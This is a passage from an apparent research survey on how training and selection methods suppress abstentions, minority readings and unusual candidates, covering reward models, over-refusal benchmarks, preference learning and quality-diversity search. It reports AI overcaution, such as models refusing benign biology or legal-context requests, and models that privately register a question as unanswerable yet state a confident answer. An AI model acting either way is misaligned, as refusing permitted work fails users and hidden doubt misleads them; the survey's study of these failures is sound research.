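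The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. With this mix, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems, while its accuracy on school arithmetic was 85% instead of 90%. The smallest model still declined only 4%, and it needed 30% unanswerable problems to learn to decline reliably.

This remedy mainly teaches models to recognise defective questions. On an answerable question, "I don't know" earned 0, the same as a wrong guess, so training did not encourage models to admit uncertainty. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, but the set contained no answerable ones, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. A manual review found about 87% of the sampled rewrites in the training data correct, so training probably rewarded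 some refusals of problems that had an answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested a wider range of questions in *AbstentionBench*. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively, because they omit information, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. But both had learned by imitating written reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

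Tülu 3 provides more direct evidence because its developers released a copy of the model after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly raised abstention, and RLVR then lowered it. But on questions with missing context, abstention had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training examples included too few of these questions. If so, the earlier drop came from the data rather than from a scorer.

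Models can stop abstaining even when they can still detect a problem. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but do not report it. This pattern would be expected if training rewarded only the final answer. It also suggests that developers could restore abstention fairly easily. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, a system prompt that described when to abstain increased abstention.

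### How reward models rate doubt and refusal

Preference reward models can penalise justified doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that one reward model scored plain statements 4.03 on average and hedged statements −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size means the plain statement wins 99.7% of comparisons. Human raters also marked hedged responses down, so the reward model may have learned the bias from them.

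*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed uncertainty, which means they more often rated a wrong answer highest. Some preference for plain answers is reasonable, because a correct answer is more useful without hedging, but not when the plain answer is wrong. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) found that reward models frequently rated an attempted answer above an abstention when the supplied context was insufficient.

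Scorers differ greatly on dangerous requests. In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) gave each scorer pairs of responses, one refusing and the other complying. Some requests were dangerous, and others were safe but contained words that suggest danger.

| Scorer | Refusal scored higher, dangerous requests | Helpful answer scored higher, safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0% | 87.2% |
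| Starling-RM-34B | 84.0% | 93.6% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0% | 41.6% |
| UltraRM-13b | 18.0% | 94.8% |

UltraRM-13b would remove most justified refusals, and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat would remove most valid answers to safe requests. On dangerous requests alone, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scores the same as ArmoRM. These scorers are old, but the results show why a test needs both safe and dangerous requests.

The safety section of the successor benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), contains only prompts for which a refusal counts as correct. Each of its 450 prompts has one refusal and three compliant answers. The leading scorers chose the refusal 88% to 97% of the time, so they no longer share UltraRM's fault. But a scorer that put refusals first for every request would get 100%. One prompt asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the benchmark treats a flat refusal as the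 right response, though some users would reasonably prefer an answer with advice on avoiding infection.

### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. The best-known sets are XSTest, with 250 hand-written prompts, and OR-Bench, with 80,000. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), XSTest's creators identified overreaction to particular words as a main cause of false refusals, as when a model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. The over-refusal rate is the share of safe prompts that a model refuses, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts both direct and indirect refusals.

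Current models rarely refuse the benign prompts in older over-refusal tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) sent 5,914 of these prompts to six models and found the classic sets "close to saturated". A low over-refusal rate on these sets is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles less familiar requests.

Refusals remain common in some specialist fields. *RefusalBench* (May 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at benign biology prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. These figures come from 12 prompts with five attempts each, so a few different prompts could have changed them considerably, and newer models may behave differently. Mistral Large 3 refused only 0.6% of attempts across the whole test, which also included less benign prompts. This doesn't show that it judges requests better, because a model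 that rarely refuses can easily look good on benign prompts.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that small models refused more harmless requests when the prompt described a legal setting, even when the user claimed official authority. Police officers and defence lawyers have ordinary reasons to ask about crimes, so over-refusal can most affect people whose work involves dangerous subjects.

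All these tests measure finished models, whose refusals can come from a reward model, the training examples or a deliberate policy. A refusal can also be justified even though the person asking is harmless. Suppose 999 students and one attacker send the same question. If helping the attacker would do more harm than helping the students would do good, the best policy is to refuse all of them, even though 99.9% of the refusals deny someone a valid answer. A scorer that favors refusing the students is more clearly wrong when their requests contain enough information to distinguish them from the attacker.

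### A third reward value

One way to preserve abstentions is to give right answers a reward of 1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1. In the earlier group of eight attempts, this raises the advantage of "I don't know" from −0.38 to +0.90. An answer with probability p of being right has an average reward of 2p − 1, so answering is better than abstaining only when p is above 50%. *TruthRL* found that a reward of this kind kept abstention at a meaningful level.

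The same reward can also make a model abstain far too often. *KARL* (2026) traces the problem to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. With seven wrong answers and one "I don't know", the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65. Lowering its reward from 0 to −0.9 doesn't change this advantage, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the gap between the rewards. Early in training, when most answers are wrong, the model can therefore learn to abstain on nearly everything. Once all eight attempts in a group are abstentions, they get the same reward, so the group provides no signal to reverse the change.

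Too large a reward for abstaining can have the same effect. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small model on school arithmetic with one reward for a correct answer and another for "I don't know". Before training, the model was right on about 70% of the problems it answered, so abstaining yielded more reward on average than answering once the reward for abstaining exceeded about 70% of the reward for a correct answer. Below that level, no run ended with the model abstaining on nearly everything. When the reward for abstaining was high enough, the trained model answered at most a fifth of the test problems, so it must have declined many it could have solved.

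*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the reward for abstaining on each question according to how confident the model seems across several attempts. This method did better than a fixed three-value reward on only 17 of 31 datasets. It could also reward errors as if they were knowledge, because a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times looks confident.

Developers can also directly penalise a model for declining to answer if they know which training questions have answers. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards a model for declining an unanswerable question and adding a correct clarification, and penalises it for declining an answerable one. Without that penalty, false refusals rose substantially and accuracy fell sharply. A penalty of 1 gave better accuracy and fewer false refusals than 0.5, with little loss on the unanswerable questions.

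Scoring the clarification separately is useful because a refusal alone often doesn't help the user. Before this training, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct declined 56.9% of the unanswerable questions but gave a correct clarification for only 30.7%. Adding examples to the prompt raised these figures to 66.2% and 60.1%, so the model was already able to give many of the missing clarifications but didn't do so by default.

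### Thresholds and separate scorers

A developer could instead state the threshold in the prompt and leave the model to apply it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points, so the models were evidently responding to the wording rather than the threshold.

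Results for larger models are mixed. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that 11 frontier models almost never abstained, even as the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 to 100. According to Moon, a 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' work found that four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored lower than a model that always abstained.

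A program outside the model can apply the threshold more consistently. Moon had each model estimate the probability that its own answer was true, corrected those estimates with labelled questions, and returned the answer only if the estimate exceeded t. Raising t therefore can never increase the number of answers. At a threshold of 0.5, this method worked clearly better than the "I abstain" line. But when Moon used one set of trivia questions to correct the estimates for another, the method did worse than that line at a threshold of 0.75.

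A developer who combines such a threshold with best-of-N should calibrate it on answers that best-of-N has already selected. The highest of 64 scores is often high partly by luck, so a threshold calibrated on single samples would let through too many wrong answers.

For dangerous requests, the equivalent is to score safety and helpfulness separately, and to use the safety score only to remove responses below a threshold. Suppose an answer about killing a frozen program scores 3 for helpfulness but −4 for safety because of the word "kill", while a refusal scores −1 and +1. Adding the scores gives −1 for the answer and 0 for the refusal, so the refusal is chosen. With a safety threshold of −5, both responses remain and the answer is chosen because it is more helpful. The threshold doesn't help if the safety scorer is so wrong about the request that it gives every useful answer −6.

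Separate scoring also protects justified refusals, but a harmful answer is more likely to pass the safety scorer when the pool is large. Suppose the safety scorer removes 99% of harmful answers, its errors are independent, and the helpfulness scorer ranks refusals last among the remaining responses. If the generator refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time, best-of-64 returns a harmful answer in about 3% of runs, compared with 96% without the safety scorer. If the generator refuses only 5% of the time, the rate with the safety scorer rises to about 46%, because the scorer has to check about 61 harmful answers per run and best-of-64 returns one if any of them passes.

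## Minority interpretations and viewpoints

A valid answer can also be unusual because few people want it. An ambiguous request has several defensible readings, each with its own right answer, and the user usually has one of them in mind. On a contested question, such as how best to reduce income inequality, informed people disagree even though they understand the question the same way.

An answer to an ambiguous request is correct if it is right under a reading that a reasonable user could intend. Once someone chooses the reading, a program can often check the answer. A contested question has no agreed answer to check against, so a single answer can at best get the facts right and justify its judgement. One can also assess a model's answers as a group, by whether they cover the main views, match how common each view is in a population, or follow the view a user asks for. A model can meet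 one of these standards and fail the others.

### Several readings, one expected answer

*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) gives the example of "the average rental price per day" for a set of films. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, averaging the two daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average duration gives $1.50.

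One study used 204 sets of database requests, each with one version that left a choice between readings open and two that settled it. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, answered 80% to 98% of the specific versions correctly. Although the models were instructed to include queries for any other supported reading, they returned both readings for only 15% to 58% of the open requests where they could compute both. In 72% to 94% of the cases where a model missed a reading, it computed that reading correctly when asked for it alone. Sometimes a model doesn't know the other reading. In an example from *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), a model that knows only the 2016 film of *The Jungle Book* can give only one of the valid answers to a question about that title.

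When a question has two valid readings, a checker with one reference answer rejects correct answers to the other reading. Xu and colleagues found 79 questions in BIRD, a standard database benchmark, that had two valid readings with different answers. For example, one question asks for the tallest superhero, and the reference names one hero although two are tied. Four models answered the 79 questions, and BIRD marked 236 of their answers wrong, but 99 of those were right under the other reading. Accepting both readings raised accuracy from 25% to 57%.

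The reading that BIRD rejects was often the more common one among the models. On questions about ties and counting, 90 answers followed the rejected reading and 37 followed the reference. Using these verdicts as rewards would train models to adopt the benchmark's conventions.

### What majority voting does to the second reading

Majority voting keeps only the most frequent answer, so it discards minority answers even when no verifier scores them. If a model interprets a question one way in 70% of attempts and another way in 30%, and always computes correctly, a single sample returns the second interpretation's answer 30% of the time. A majority vote over 25 samples returns it about 2% of the time.

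The size of the loss depends on whether the competing answers agree. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) considers a pool of 20 responses, eight of which give the same correct answer. Voting returns the correct answer 97.8% of the time if the other 12 all differ, but only 20.5% of the time if they agree with each other. Ambiguity tends to make the competing answers agree, because they are based on the same, more common reading.

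That result comes from a calculation rather than a test on ambiguous questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured the effect of voting on 198 hard science problems with two small models. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the problems for one model and 66% for the other, while average accuracy rose slightly for both. Voting could remove a less common interpretation in the same way, without affecting average accuracy.

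Samples from one model may often all miss the minority reading, which leaves voting little to remove. On 55 of Xu and colleagues' requests, five samples from the same model included both readings in at most 14 cases. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, also found that independent samples did not recover the range of readings. When samples do disagree, that is useful evidence that the request may be ambiguous. *Mirror-Consistency* (2024) has the model examine disagreements between its answers instead of simply discarding the minority answers.

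### How an 80% preference becomes a million to one

On contested questions, the standard way of learning from preferences can nearly eliminate a minority answer even if it fits the raters' choices perfectly. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove this for two possible outputs, A and B. Let p be the share of raters who prefer A. The proof has two steps:

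1. The Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly when r(A) − r(B) = ln(p/(1 − p)).
2. The optimum of KL-regularised training multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β).

Putting the first into the second gives

π(A)/π(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

If 80% of raters prefer A, the starting model favours neither, and β = 0.1, the odds of A over B are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576 to 1. If the starting model had favoured B by four to one, the odds would still be 262,144 to 1 for A. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. At the lower end, a 55% majority gives odds of about 500 million to one.

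This happens because the method treats the share of raters who prefer A as a measure of how much better A is. An 80% share could mean that every rater finds A slightly better and picks it four times out of five, or that four raters in five always pick A and the fifth always picks B. The reward is the same in both cases. Strongly favouring A filters out noise in the first case, but in the second it removes a view that a fifth of the raters consistently hold. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that much of the disagreement in their training data, where raters differed 37% of the time, may be noise.

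Their method, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty into two parts. One part, with weight β, keeps outputs close to what the starting model would write. The other, with weight α, rewards entropy, or spread across outputs. Ordinary training gives both the same weight. With separate weights, the odds become

π(A)/π(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)]^(β/α) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/α).

The table shows the result for β = 0.1 and a starting model that favours neither output.

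| Entropy weight | Odds of A if 55% prefer it | Odds of A if 80% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 (ordinary training) | 7 to 1 | 1,048,576 to 1 |
| α = 0.2 | 2.7 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |
| α = 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

At α = 1, the model reproduces the raters' proportions. A developer could get the same odds in this example by raising β to 1 in ordinary training, but that would also preserve the starting model's biases in full, so a bias of nine to one would remain. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, that bias shrinks to 1.25 to one.

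Like other entropy bonuses, this one also preserves wrong answers. If 95% of raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, a model trained with α = 1 gives the wrong one 5% of the time. Slocum and colleagues got the best results with a setting between ordinary training and full proportionality, and quality fell when they increased variety further.

### Measurements where people disagree

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how well scorers track human opinion on open-ended requests. They collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses, then compared the average ratings with scores from six leading reward models and four language-model judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the responses. The scores matched human ratings markedly less well for the responses that divided raters most and for responses of similar average quality.

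Some of this drop is probably statistical. When ratings are spread across the scale, their averages tend to fall near the middle, leaving little difference between responses for a scorer to track. The most divisive subsets were also small, at 15 to 120 responses. Because the comparison uses average ratings, it can't show whether scores match the larger group of raters more closely than the smaller one. It does suggest that many score differences between divisive responses are arbitrary, and best-of-N would still use these differences to choose a response.

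Evidence from trained models is also mixed. On PRISM, a set of questions about values and controversial topics, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 Think line lost 78% of the base model's variety, measured by sentence embeddings. This loss, like the line's losses on other tasks, may come from the examples it imitated rather than from a scorer.

The 78% may also overstate the loss of viewpoints. On a measure of logical relations, the Think model's answers still contradicted each other on balance, although Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reflected different viewpoints or incoherence. The Instruct model's answers no longer did, which is better evidence that its range of positions had narrowed. Embeddings can mislead here. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), answers to the same prompt that expressed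 different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, compared with about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts.

### Changing what the scorer rewards

A reward model can predict the whole spread of ratings instead of a single score. This would separate a response that everyone finds acceptable from one that some people love and others hate. It requires more raters per response. If a fifth of people hold a view, three randomly chosen raters will include none of them 51% of the time, while 25 raters will include none only 0.4% of the time. The system must also use the predicted spread, for example by returning two answers when it predicts that raters will disagree. If it still picks the response with the highest average rating, it will discard the minority's answer as before.

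MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method that Slocum and colleagues cite, trains a model to maximize the benefit to the worst-off group instead of the average benefit. Suppose 80% of users want answer A, 20% want answer B, and each user gets a benefit of 1 from the preferred answer and 0 from the other. Always giving A yields an average of 0.8 but gives the minority 0. Giving each answer half the time yields 0.5 for both groups. If a compromise answer gave everyone 0.6, MaxMin-RLHF would choose it. But a group of 1% counts as much as one of 99%, so the result depends heavily on how the developer defines the groups.

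Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, instead let the developer set a target for how often each view should appear. If ordinary training would express view s with probability p(s) and the target is q(s), the new optimum is proportional to

p(s)^(1 − w) · q(s)^w,

where w, between 0 and 1, grows with the strength of the penalty for missing the target. Suppose ordinary training favours A by 4¹⁰ to 1 and the target is 4 to 1. At w = 0.5, the odds are still 2,048 to 1, and even at w = 0.9 they are about 14 to 1, so a weak penalty does little for a view that training has nearly eliminated.

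This method, unlike a higher entropy weight, leaves the relative probabilities of answers that express the same view unchanged, so a poor argument for B does not become more likely relative to a good one. However, someone has to choose the target mix of views, and a judge model has to identify the view in each answer. Dierking and colleagues have tested a practical version in only two small settings, where it brought the mix closer to the target while still improving the reward.

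### Returning more than one answer

When a request is ambiguous, a system can state each reading and answer it. Saparina and Lapata trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to do this. They rewarded it for the share of valid answers it found on ambiguous requests, and for the share of its answers that were right on clear ones. After training, it gave every valid answer to 74% of ambiguous database requests, up from 4%. On ambiguous questions about a text passage, that figure rose from 46% to 61%. But on clear passage questions, only 41% of the answers it offered were right, about the same as before training, so users would have had to sort through many wrong answers.

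Training a model to give several answers can also make its first answer worse. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list three possible diagnoses for a patient. Its coverage score for correct diagnoses was 0.79, compared with 0.62 for three samples from a model trained to give one answer, but its first diagnosis was less accurate (42% versus 50%). In programming, however, the same approach improved the first answer as well, from 29% to 49%.

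Xu and colleagues avoided most of these drawbacks by using one model call to decide whether a request has more than one reading, and further calls to answer each reading. Compared with giving a single answer, this raised the share of ambiguous requests for which every reading was returned by 29 to 63 percentage points, without lowering precision on clear requests. It uses more computation, but in simulated conversations it needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking the user to clarify.

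### Can users just ask for the other view?

There is a good argument for always giving the most common view. Many users want one sensible answer, and those who want something else can ask for it. Suppose 80% of users hold view A, 20% hold view B, and each wants an answer that reflects their own view. A model that always gives A satisfies 80% of users. A model that gives A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time satisfies only 68% (0.8² + 0.2²), because it often gives people the view they don't hold. Matching the population's proportions makes more sense when someone will see many outputs, or when the concern is a model's influence on public opinion.

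A default interpretation serves users who want the less common one only if they know they can ask for it and the model can provide it. When a request is ambiguous, users often don't know there is another interpretation, and a plausible number gives them little reason to ask. Xu and colleagues' models could usually compute the other interpretation, but their answers indicated that there was a choice in only 38% to 70% of the open requests.

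Training can weaken a model's ability to express opposing views on contested questions. Dierking and colleagues used questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible, and trained models to favour one side of a value such as tolerance for uncertainty. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With further training, they increasingly chose it even when the prompt told them to follow the opposite principle. By the end, there were almost no questions on which Llama-3.1 could follow instructions for both sides. When models answered in their own words, the decline came later in training, and some models that no longer picked the other option could still argue for it.

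This is a warning about one-sided training and does not measure how ordinary chatbots behave. GPT-4.1 mini, one of the models tested, had already been through OpenAI's own training and was highly steerable when the experiment began.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tested released models on tasks such as predicting a person's survey answers from a description and earlier answers. Standard instruction training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons with base models and raised it in 7. Some losses were small, such as a drop of 0.5 to 2.2 points from about 42% on individual answers to the World Values Survey. Asking for a minority view therefore probably still works in many cases, but less reliably than proponents of a default assume.

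Developers may be able to repair this without changing the default. Sorensen and colleagues trained base models on many collections of varied human answers, and the resulting models were usually as steerable as the base models and sometimes more so. Dierking and colleagues found that their models had mostly lost the ability to recognise which answer fitted the requested view, and that refusal explained few of the failures. Llama-3.1 at first followed instructions for both sides on almost no questions. After brief training on recognition alone, it did so on more than 90% of new questions and largely kept its default. However, the recognition questions were worded much like the steering instructions, so some of this recovery may not carry over to requests users phrase in their own words.

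## Creative solutions and search that keeps many kinds of candidate

Some search methods deliberately keep low-scoring candidates that differ from the rest. If such a method finds better solutions than a search that keeps only the top scorers, with the same generator and scorer, then the top-scorer search was discarding useful candidates. Maximin and stochastic selection gave modest evidence of this in mathematical reasoning. Other evidence comes from robotics and from systems that improve programs over many rounds. In both, the useful candidate is usually a poor solution that could have been developed into a good one, so losing it resembles losing a valid opening in beam search.

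### When a better score leads the wrong way

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a problem deceptive if a search that follows the score is unlikely to reach the goal. They compare such a problem to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens when you push them together.

They tested this with a simulated robot in mazes. A small neural network steered the robot, and an evolutionary algorithm repeatedly made altered copies of the highest-scoring networks. In the ordinary version, a network scored higher the closer its robot finished to the goal. Robots stuck in dead ends near the goal therefore scored well, while the right path through the harder maze first led through positions with much lower scores.

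The alternative, novelty search, ignored the distance to the goal. It gave a network a high score if its robot finished far from where other robots had finished. It checked whether a robot had reached the goal only so that the search could stop. A third version selected networks at random.

| What the search selected for | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 |
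| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 attempts on average, compared with 56,334 for the ordinary search. On the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal was no better than selecting at random.

The score was a poor guide here because it ignored the walls. A score based on distance along the corridors would have risen steadily on the right path, and an ordinary search would probably have done well. Novelty search also needs a limited range of possible behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley removed two walls so that robots could wander off into empty space, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for the ordinary search. A language model can likewise vary its output endlessly without getting closer to a solution, so rewarding difference alone is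 unlikely to work well.

### Keeping the best candidate of each kind

MAP-Elites, a widely used quality-diversity method, uses the score but limits which candidates compete. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe these steps:

1. The user chooses a performance score and some dimensions of difference, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides each dimension into ranges to form a grid.
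2. The program generates random candidates and places each in the cell that matches its features, keeping only the best in each cell.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes an altered copy of the candidate there.
4. It scores the copy and finds the matching cell.
5. If that cell is empty or its occupant scores lower, the copy takes the place. Otherwise the program discards the copy.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out.

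Because step 3 ignores scores, a mediocre candidate with its own cell is as likely to be developed further as the best one.

Suppose a system is looking for a fast program that finds two numbers in a list that add up to a given total. The grid has four cells, one for each combination of program length (short or long) and whether the program sorts the list first. The scores in this example are invented.

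| New program | Cell | Score | MAP-Elites | Search that keeps only the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: compare every pair | Unsorted, short | 50 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| B, from A: sort, then compare every pair | Sorted, short | 45 | Keeps it (empty cell) | Discards it |
| C, from A: compare every pair, with shortcuts | Unsorted, long | 60 | Keeps it (empty cell) | Replaces A |
| D, from C: a slower variant | Unsorted, long | 55 | Discards it | Discards it |
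| E, from B: sort, then work inwards from both ends | Sorted, long | 95 | Keeps it (empty cell) | Never generates it |

Sorting takes time, so program B is slower than A. But once the list is sorted, a program can start with the smallest and largest numbers and move inwards, which avoids most comparisons.

Suppose 5% of edits to an unsorted program add sorting, which produces B, and 10% of edits to B produce E. MAP-Elites then needs about 20 edits to get B and, if it picks B a third of the time, about 30 more to get E. A search that keeps only the best program has to make both changes in one edit, which has a 0.5% chance of happening and so takes about 200 attempts. A language model that has already learned the method might write E immediately, so keeping B matters less with a stronger generator.

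Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance, using each to evolve neural networks that recognise patterns in an eight-pixel image. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites did better even when they counted only the best network from each run. They also traced the ancestors of four randomly chosen networks from the final grid and found that the lines of descent often crossed many regions. These results were preliminary, and the task was already known to be deceptive.

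### Stories and poems

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) applies MAP-Elites to creative writing. One language model writes new texts based on earlier ones, and another rates their quality and places them on a scale such as romance to horror. The comparison method keeps the 100 texts with the highest quality ratings, whatever their kind.

People then judged a selection of texts from each method without knowing which method had produced them. They gave the quality-diversity texts an average quality rating of 3.90, compared with 3.53 for texts from the quality-only search, which selected only for the AI judge's quality ratings. On a combined measure of quality and variety, the scores were 0.772 and 0.650. The combined measure favours a method that tries to fill every category, so the difference in quality ratings is more surprising.

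But sampling many times from one fixed prompt with three varied examples did almost as well on the combined measure (0.767) and better on quality (4.13). The judges were co-authors and their colleagues, and they saw only a small sample of the texts.

In one test, GPT-4 wrote poems to fill a grid of five genres and five tones. The best ratings from each cell added up to 130 out of a possible 250, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without guidance. Giving GPT-4 a target genre and tone for each rewrite filled the grid better, but asking for new poems with randomly chosen genres and tones worked about as well. If a developer can name the kinds of candidate in advance, asking for each one may be enough.

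### Islands of programs

Systems that evolve programs use a language model to edit existing programs and an evaluator to run and score the results. According to *EvoMaestro* (2026), many of these systems divide the programs into islands, which are groups that evolve separately and sometimes exchange members. A weak program can survive because it doesn't compete with the best program on another island.

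*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, which keeps programs on separate islands. It periodically clears the lowest-scoring islands and restarts them from programs on better ones. On a problem of building a large set of vectors, FunSearch found a full-sized set in two of five runs. With a single island, it found large sets but never a full-sized one. This is only weak evidence that multiple islands help, because if they made no difference, both successes would still fall among the five runs with multiple islands 22% of the time.

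*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general system for improving programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the system's program database as using islands or MAP-Elites to balance variety and performance. Google DeepMind (2026) credits AlphaEvolve with helping to solve some of Paul Erdős's mathematical problems. Novikov and colleagues found that results worsened without evolution, but removing evolution also stops the system from building on earlier programs, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of variety. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents an open-source system, tests this more closely by removing one component at a time. It found that MAP-Elites and the pattern of exchange between islands were key to beating AlphaEvolve's results.

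More recent ablations tested different ways of separating candidates. In *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a language model creates new input variables for predictive models. Merging all the islands into one pool hurt performance more than any other change tested. But *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) found that keeping islands strictly separate was worse than combining programs from different islands. Results were best when the system combined programs across islands half the time, the highest rate tested. Removing the grouping of programs within islands significantly worsened results.

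More islands don't always help. In *AdaEvolve* (2026), five fixed islands did worse than two at packing circles into a square (2.589 versus 2.619). They did better on a signal-processing task (0.609 versus 0.551), but the uncertainty on the higher score (0.081) was larger than the difference. On both tasks, the change that hurt most was removing the step that gives the language model new tactics when progress stalls. Telling the model to try a different approach may therefore matter more than how the system stores its results.

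### Archives of earlier agents

The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) is a coding agent that edits its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions and can return to any of them. If a version solves a fraction a of its test tasks and has n working children (versions made directly from it), its chance of being chosen for further development is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n).

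An agent that solves 20% of tasks and has no working children gets a weight of 0.047, while one that solves 50% and has four such children gets 0.1, so the weaker agent is chosen almost half as often as the stronger one. However, the archive admits only agents that can still edit code.

*Hyperagents* (2026) extends this system beyond programming to tasks such as predicting whether conferences accepted papers and designing rewards for training robots. The table shows the results of changing the rules for keeping or choosing earlier agents.

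| Test | Full system | Always develop the top scorer | Keep only the latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Darwin Godel Machine*, SWE-bench (software repairs) | 50.0% | 39.7% | 23.0% |
| *Darwin Godel Machine*, Polyglot (programming exercises) | 38.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% |
| *Hyperagents*, paper review | 0.710 | Not tested | 0.0 |
| *Hyperagents*, robot rewards | 0.372 | Not tested | 0.116 |

The middle column is more relevant to selection by score. It shows a loss of 8 to 10 points when the system always developed the top scorer. The last column shows the largest losses, but it doesn't test selection by score, because without an archive the system continues from its latest version even if an earlier one was better. The zero for paper review in that column is also partly a formatting problem, since the starting agent scored zero for failing to answer in the required form.

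The 8-point gap on Polyglot amounts to four of 50 tasks. In three repeated runs, the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap. The best SWE-bench agent's history also fits the idea of deception. Two of the agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, but later versions built on them surpassed all earlier ones.

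Keeping an archive doesn't guarantee that a search will escape a dead end. In *Hyperagents*, the robot's final task was to raise its body as high as possible, and jumping achieves this better than standing tall. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine customised for the task also kept an archive, but it often produced rewards that only trained the robot to stand tall. The full hyperagent system, which could also rewrite its method for improving itself, nearly always found rewards that led to jumping.

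### AlphaGo's move 37

Learned scorers can also find unusual actions that people would overlook. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in the second game of their match. AlphaGo astonished professional commentators with move 37. Its policy network, which had learned to predict human moves, estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about 1 in 10,000.

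AlphaGo used that prediction to decide which moves to examine first, and a separate estimate of winning chances to decide which were good. At each point, its search followed the move with the highest total of

average value so far + c · P · √N/(1 + n),

where P is the policy network's probability for the move, N the number of simulations so far from that position, n the number that tried this move, and c a constant. With c = 5, an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets a bonus of 0.05 after 10,000 simulations and 0.5 after a million, on a scale where a loss is −1 and a win is +1. The search therefore reaches unlikely moves late, but can still reach them. If a move then leads to good positions, its average value keeps the search coming back to it.

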